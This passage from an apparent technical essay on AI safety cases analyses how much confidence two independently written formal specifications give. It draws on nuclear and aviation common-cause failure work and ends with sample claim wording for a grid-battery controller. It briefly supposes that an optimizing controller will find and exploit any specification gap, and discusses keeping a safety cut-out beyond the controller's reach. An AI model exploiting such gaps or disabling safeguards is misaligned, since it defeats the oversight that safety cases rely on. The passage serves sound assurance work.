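Borrowing a value of $\beta$ from elsewhere would be a mistake. Existing analyses of common-cause failure in nuclear control systems focus mainly on hardware, as Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, and hardware is a poor guide to authoring errors. A second pump of the same design gives a plant some protection because the two pumps can wear out at different times, but a second copy of a specification has the same gaps as the first, so its $\beta$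 is 1. $\beta$ can be below 1 only if the teams writing the specifications worked and thought differently.

Until someone measures $\beta$, an assessor should try a range of values. Both teams miss the hazard 1.8% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 5.3% of the time if it is 0.5. If the case for deploying the battery holds at 1.8% but not at 5.3%, it depends on the unmeasured value of $\beta$.

### When nobody knows the dependence

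An assessor who doesn't know how two teams' errors are related can still put an upper limit on how often both miss the hazard. They can't both miss it more often than the team with the lower miss rate does, so if each team misses it 10% of the time, both miss it at most 10% of the time. This limit is one of the *Fréchet bounds*, which hold whatever the dependence between the errors. In this example, an assessor who relies on the bound alone gives the second team no credit, because the limit is the same as one team's miss rate.

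Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) combine two diverse lines of evidence for a claim by multiplying the doubts that each leaves. They then multiply the resulting confidence by their confidence in the sideclaim that the two lines are diverse enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that they are diverse enough, it drops to 89.5%.

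That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes it a harsh way to treat a doubtful sideclaim. If the independence assumption fails, the testing evidence doesn't disappear. An assessor could instead fall back on the Fréchet bound whenever the sideclaim is false. For the two specification teams, suppose the sideclaim is that the correlation is at most 0.3, and the assessor has 80% confidence in it. The chance that both teams missed the hazard is then at most

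$$0.8 \times 3.7\% + 0.2 \times 10\% \approx 5\%.$$

This assumes that each team's 10% error rate holds whether or not the sideclaim is true. It credits the second team with halving the doubt and shows why the team should not get more credit.

Suppose the assessor's doubts about the other three subclaims are 2% for the intent, 3% for the hazard list and 2% for the world model. Since all four subclaims must hold, the doubt about the whole claim is at most the sum of the separate doubts, again however they depend on each other. This limit is 17% with one team and 12% with two. Further work on the formulas can't bring it below 7%, so the project's money may be better spent on the hazard list.

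#### One hazard or many?

A real specification has to deal with many hazards, and how an assessor combines them changes what the result means. For an argument split up by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby weight the confidence in each part by its share of the total concern. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%. If confidence in those parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

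This average suits a claim about how much of the risk the specification deals with. A claim that the specification has no gap is much stronger. Suppose there are ten equally important hazards, with a 5% chance that both teams missed any given one. The weighted average is 95%, but the chance of at least one shared gap is 40% if the ten outcomes are independent, and could be as high as 50% if they are not. A safety case that gives "95% confidence in the specification" should specify which claim is meant, especially if the AI system will be searching for a gap.

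### A short specification that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is sound. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

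Let $p_A$ be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Both can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does, which gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

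Imperfection is a property of channel B as a whole. The channel either has a fault somewhere or it doesn't, whichever demand arrives, so the covariance term used for two ordinary programs doesn't apply here.

The result holds only if perfection guarantees that the channel never fails, does not depend on the particular demand, and has a probability that describes chance in how developers produce such channels rather than an assessor's ignorance. Littlewood and Rushby note that a valid proof doesn't make a channel perfect in this sense, because the proof is relative to a specification that may be flawed. They define perfection by the safety properties that *should* have been in the safety case, whether or not they were.

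An assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor will probably trust channel B less too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a term $C$, and bound the probability of failure by approximately

$$C + P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's own probabilities. With values they consider plausible, this comes to $10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2}$, or 2 in 100,000.

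They also describe a method that doesn't assume the assessor's beliefs are independent, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, we can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The remaining 15% matters far more than the tiny failure rate, because the method doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be if either claim is false.

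#### Would this work for specifications?

A project might try to use the same argument by writing a comprehensive specification and adding a very short, conservative one. For the battery, the short specification might be: *always, if any cell is above 45°C, the battery is disconnected.* The controller must satisfy both, so an unsafe run gets through only if the comprehensive specification permits it and the short one is imperfect. The short one is simple enough that one can reasonably hope it is perfect. The mathematics carries over, but Littlewood and Rushby wrote about working channels, so applying it to specifications is an inference.

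But the short specification has to cover every hazard in the claim. It may be perfect against overheating and do nothing to prevent electric shock. If the safety case claims protection against both, channel B is certainly imperfect, and the product is just $p_A$. The project would have to limit the claim to overheating or write a short rule for each hazard.

$C$ will also be larger than in a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby thought values as low as 1 in 10 million plausible for common causes alone, because the two channels share little except the critical safety requirements, around which the whole safety case is built. Two specifications may also share a world model, which may contain faulty temperature readings. If the assessor puts the chance of such a shared fault at 1%, the total is at least 1%, however small the product is.

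A more basic difficulty is that $p_A$ is a rate over randomly arriving demands, whereas a planner may use a profitable gap every time. The safe assumption is then $p_A = 1$, which makes the bound $C + P_B$. With Littlewood and Rushby's figures, the bound rises 500-fold, from 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The short specification would still be well worth having, but it would provide nearly all the assurance, so the assessor should concentrate the checking there.

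The short rule will also cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which Littlewood and Rushby count as a separate type of failure. An unnecessary shutdown costs money if the battery is used to trade electricity, but it could kill people if the battery keeps a hospital running, and the safety case would have to include that risk.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". The channel no longer has to be perfect, but $C$ would still have to include a mistaken intent or a shared thermometer fault.

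#### Give the short rule its own sensor

The project can reduce $C$ by running the short rule as a separate monitor with its own thermometer and switch. Littlewood and Rushby analyse similar arrangements for aircraft and note that software tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a formal requirement. They also show why the requirement should come from the hazard rather than from the design of a component.

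In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London. Their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one selected could not put its commands on the data bus. Another component monitored the fuel levels independently and generated a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored such warnings unless both control computers had failed.

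Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which was in the requirements of more than one component. Monitoring each component against its own requirements would probably not have helped. A rule that every tank feeding an engine must contain enough fuel would have addressed the danger directly. The equivalent for the battery is a rule about cell temperature, rather than about whether the controller responds correctly to its alarm.

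### Two lines of argument

A safety case can also use two different arguments for one claim. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright study a system supported by one argument from testing and another from formal verification. The tests depend on an *oracle*, which decides whether each output is right, and the verification depends on a specification. If people misunderstood what the system should do, both the oracle and the specification may be wrong.

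Littlewood and Wright modelled these links with a Bayesian belief network, which represents how each uncertain fact affects the others. They used it to assess the claim that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. In one example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the specification, the system passes 4,602 tests, and the verification succeeds. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but with the same evidence and initial confidence it is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong.

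With less extreme assumptions, a second line of argument can be quite valuable. In another of their examples, either argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. A safety case that multiplied the separate doubts would put the remaining doubt at 1.4%, which is too low by a factor of about three.

Adding a successful verification to passed tests can even reduce confidence. In a third example, the assessor begins with 80% confidence in the claim. Passing 10,006 tests raises it to 99.96%, and successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. This happens because Littlewood and Wright assume that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification, so a successful proof makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. They acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic.

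The mechanism behind it matters for guaranteed-safe AI even so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a specification is too lax, that every proposed controller satisfies a lax one, and that half of them satisfy a correct one. If the first controller passes, the chance that the specification is lax rises to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 18\%.$$

The proof is still good evidence about the controller, but if it was easy, an assessor should look again at the specification. The same applies if the controller satisfies two specifications at the first attempt.

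Littlewood and Wright also mention cases where two lines of argument differ only in who carried them out. They consider such arguments plausible where hard evidence is scarce and much depends on expert judgement, since separate teams may give "some protection against identical human mistakes". Author redundancy closely fits this type of argument. An assessor will usually get more from a second line that also uses a different kind of evidence, such as operators' verdicts on real incidents.

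### What credit do regulators give?

Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly set a *claim limit*, the highest reliability they will accept whatever the calculation gives. For any one system, they typically reject claims of a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Civil nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. The limit allows for the doubt about the requirements that will always remain, and keeps $C$ large enough to cover dependence that nobody has identified.

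A similar limit would suit specification teams, but it would need different figures, because the nuclear ones concern failures on demand in mature engineering rather than the probability that a document contains a gap. For example, an assessor might decide never to accept a claim that the probability of two teams sharing a particular gap is below 1%, and not to lower the estimate for a third team without evidence about errors shared by all three. The safety case should present such figures as judgements.

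UK nuclear assessors also look for independent confidence-building, which includes a complete and preferably diverse check of the finished software by a team independent of its suppliers. This check serves as a condition of acceptance, so the applicant doesn't have to turn it into a probability.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts more weight on consequences. Under the policy it quotes from its earlier decision SRM-SECY-93-087, an applicant must analyse each postulated common failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of protection. According to the NRC's notice on the draft of its current guidance, the applicant must also assess how any common failure it has not prevented would affect plant safety.

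Diversity can also spare an applicant some of this analysis. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, explained in a draft that the guidance at the time gave three ways to eliminate a common-cause hazard from further consideration, one of which was to use diversity (NEI, 2021). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced that version of the guidance in May 2024.

The American approach transfers well to specifications because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a correlation. The assessor supposes that both teams have permitted charging in test mode and asks what would then prevent a fire. If a thermal cut-out that the controller can't influence would prevent it, the safety case can still hold despite the shared gap. If nothing would, the project should probably add a safeguard before paying for a third specification.

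In aviation, guidelines such as DO-178C set five levels of rigour for software, according to risk. Littlewood and Rushby cite a paper by experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe, who were concerned that even the most careful development might not give enough confidence in flight-critical software. The experts recommended fault tolerance, such as diverse implementations or a simple design. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as another kind of claim limit, which applies to any complex system with a single channel. A regulator can ask for a second implementation because doubt remains about the first, without allowing the applicant to multiply the two failure rates.

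#### Guidance for AI safety cases

Recent work on AI safety cases can accommodate specification error but doesn't supply a standard discount for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. The paper discusses a defeater against the evidence for this claim. The developer would have to defeat it, mitigate it or accept it as a residual doubt. Developers could treat a missing requirement in a formal specification the same way, though the worked example concerns monitoring.

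*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* conjectures that high confidence will be very hard to reach even for individual claims, and harder still for a whole safety case. It suggests that several diverse arguments for a claim might help, which is the hope behind author redundancy, but it leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) likewise rely on assessors and subject experts for the basic probabilities in their method, and they list model fidelity, independence and completeness among the conditions that a sideclaim might state.

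### Wording that an assessor could defend

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement. An assessor should also consider how well the argument has withstood challenges and what doubts remain. To make a defensible claim about two specifications, a developer should therefore give a percentage and explain what it covers, where the discount came from, what happens if both teams are wrong, and what would make the developer withdraw the claim.

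The wording below uses the figures from the test-mode example. It applies only if the teams have completed enough practice tasks to support the 10% error rate and the limit on correlation. A project without that evidence should not claim a numerical increase in confidence from the second team's work, and should describe that work as a way of finding mistakes.

> This claim concerns the grid battery at the named site and hazard 14, charging while the alarm is in test mode. We have 95% confidence that the controller's safety specification forbids this hazard, provided that the written intent, the hazard list and the world model are correct. Two teams drafted specifications separately, and the controller must satisfy both. On comparable practice tasks, each team missed about 10% of known hazards. We assume only that the correlation between the teams' errors is at most 0.3, and we have 80% confidence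 in that limit. If the limit is wrong, we give the second team no credit. We allow up to a further 7% for errors in the intent, the hazard list and the world model, which both teams shared. These percentages describe our doubt about the specification and are not accident rates. The controller searches for profitable plans, so we assume that it will find any gap that exists. If both specifications permit the hazard, a thermal cut-out with its own sensor will disconnect the battery. A separate part of this safety case supports our claim that the controller cannot change or disable the cut-out. We will withdraw the claim about hazard 14 if anyone finds a shared gap or an undisclosed common source, or if the controller, the world model or the use of the battery changes.
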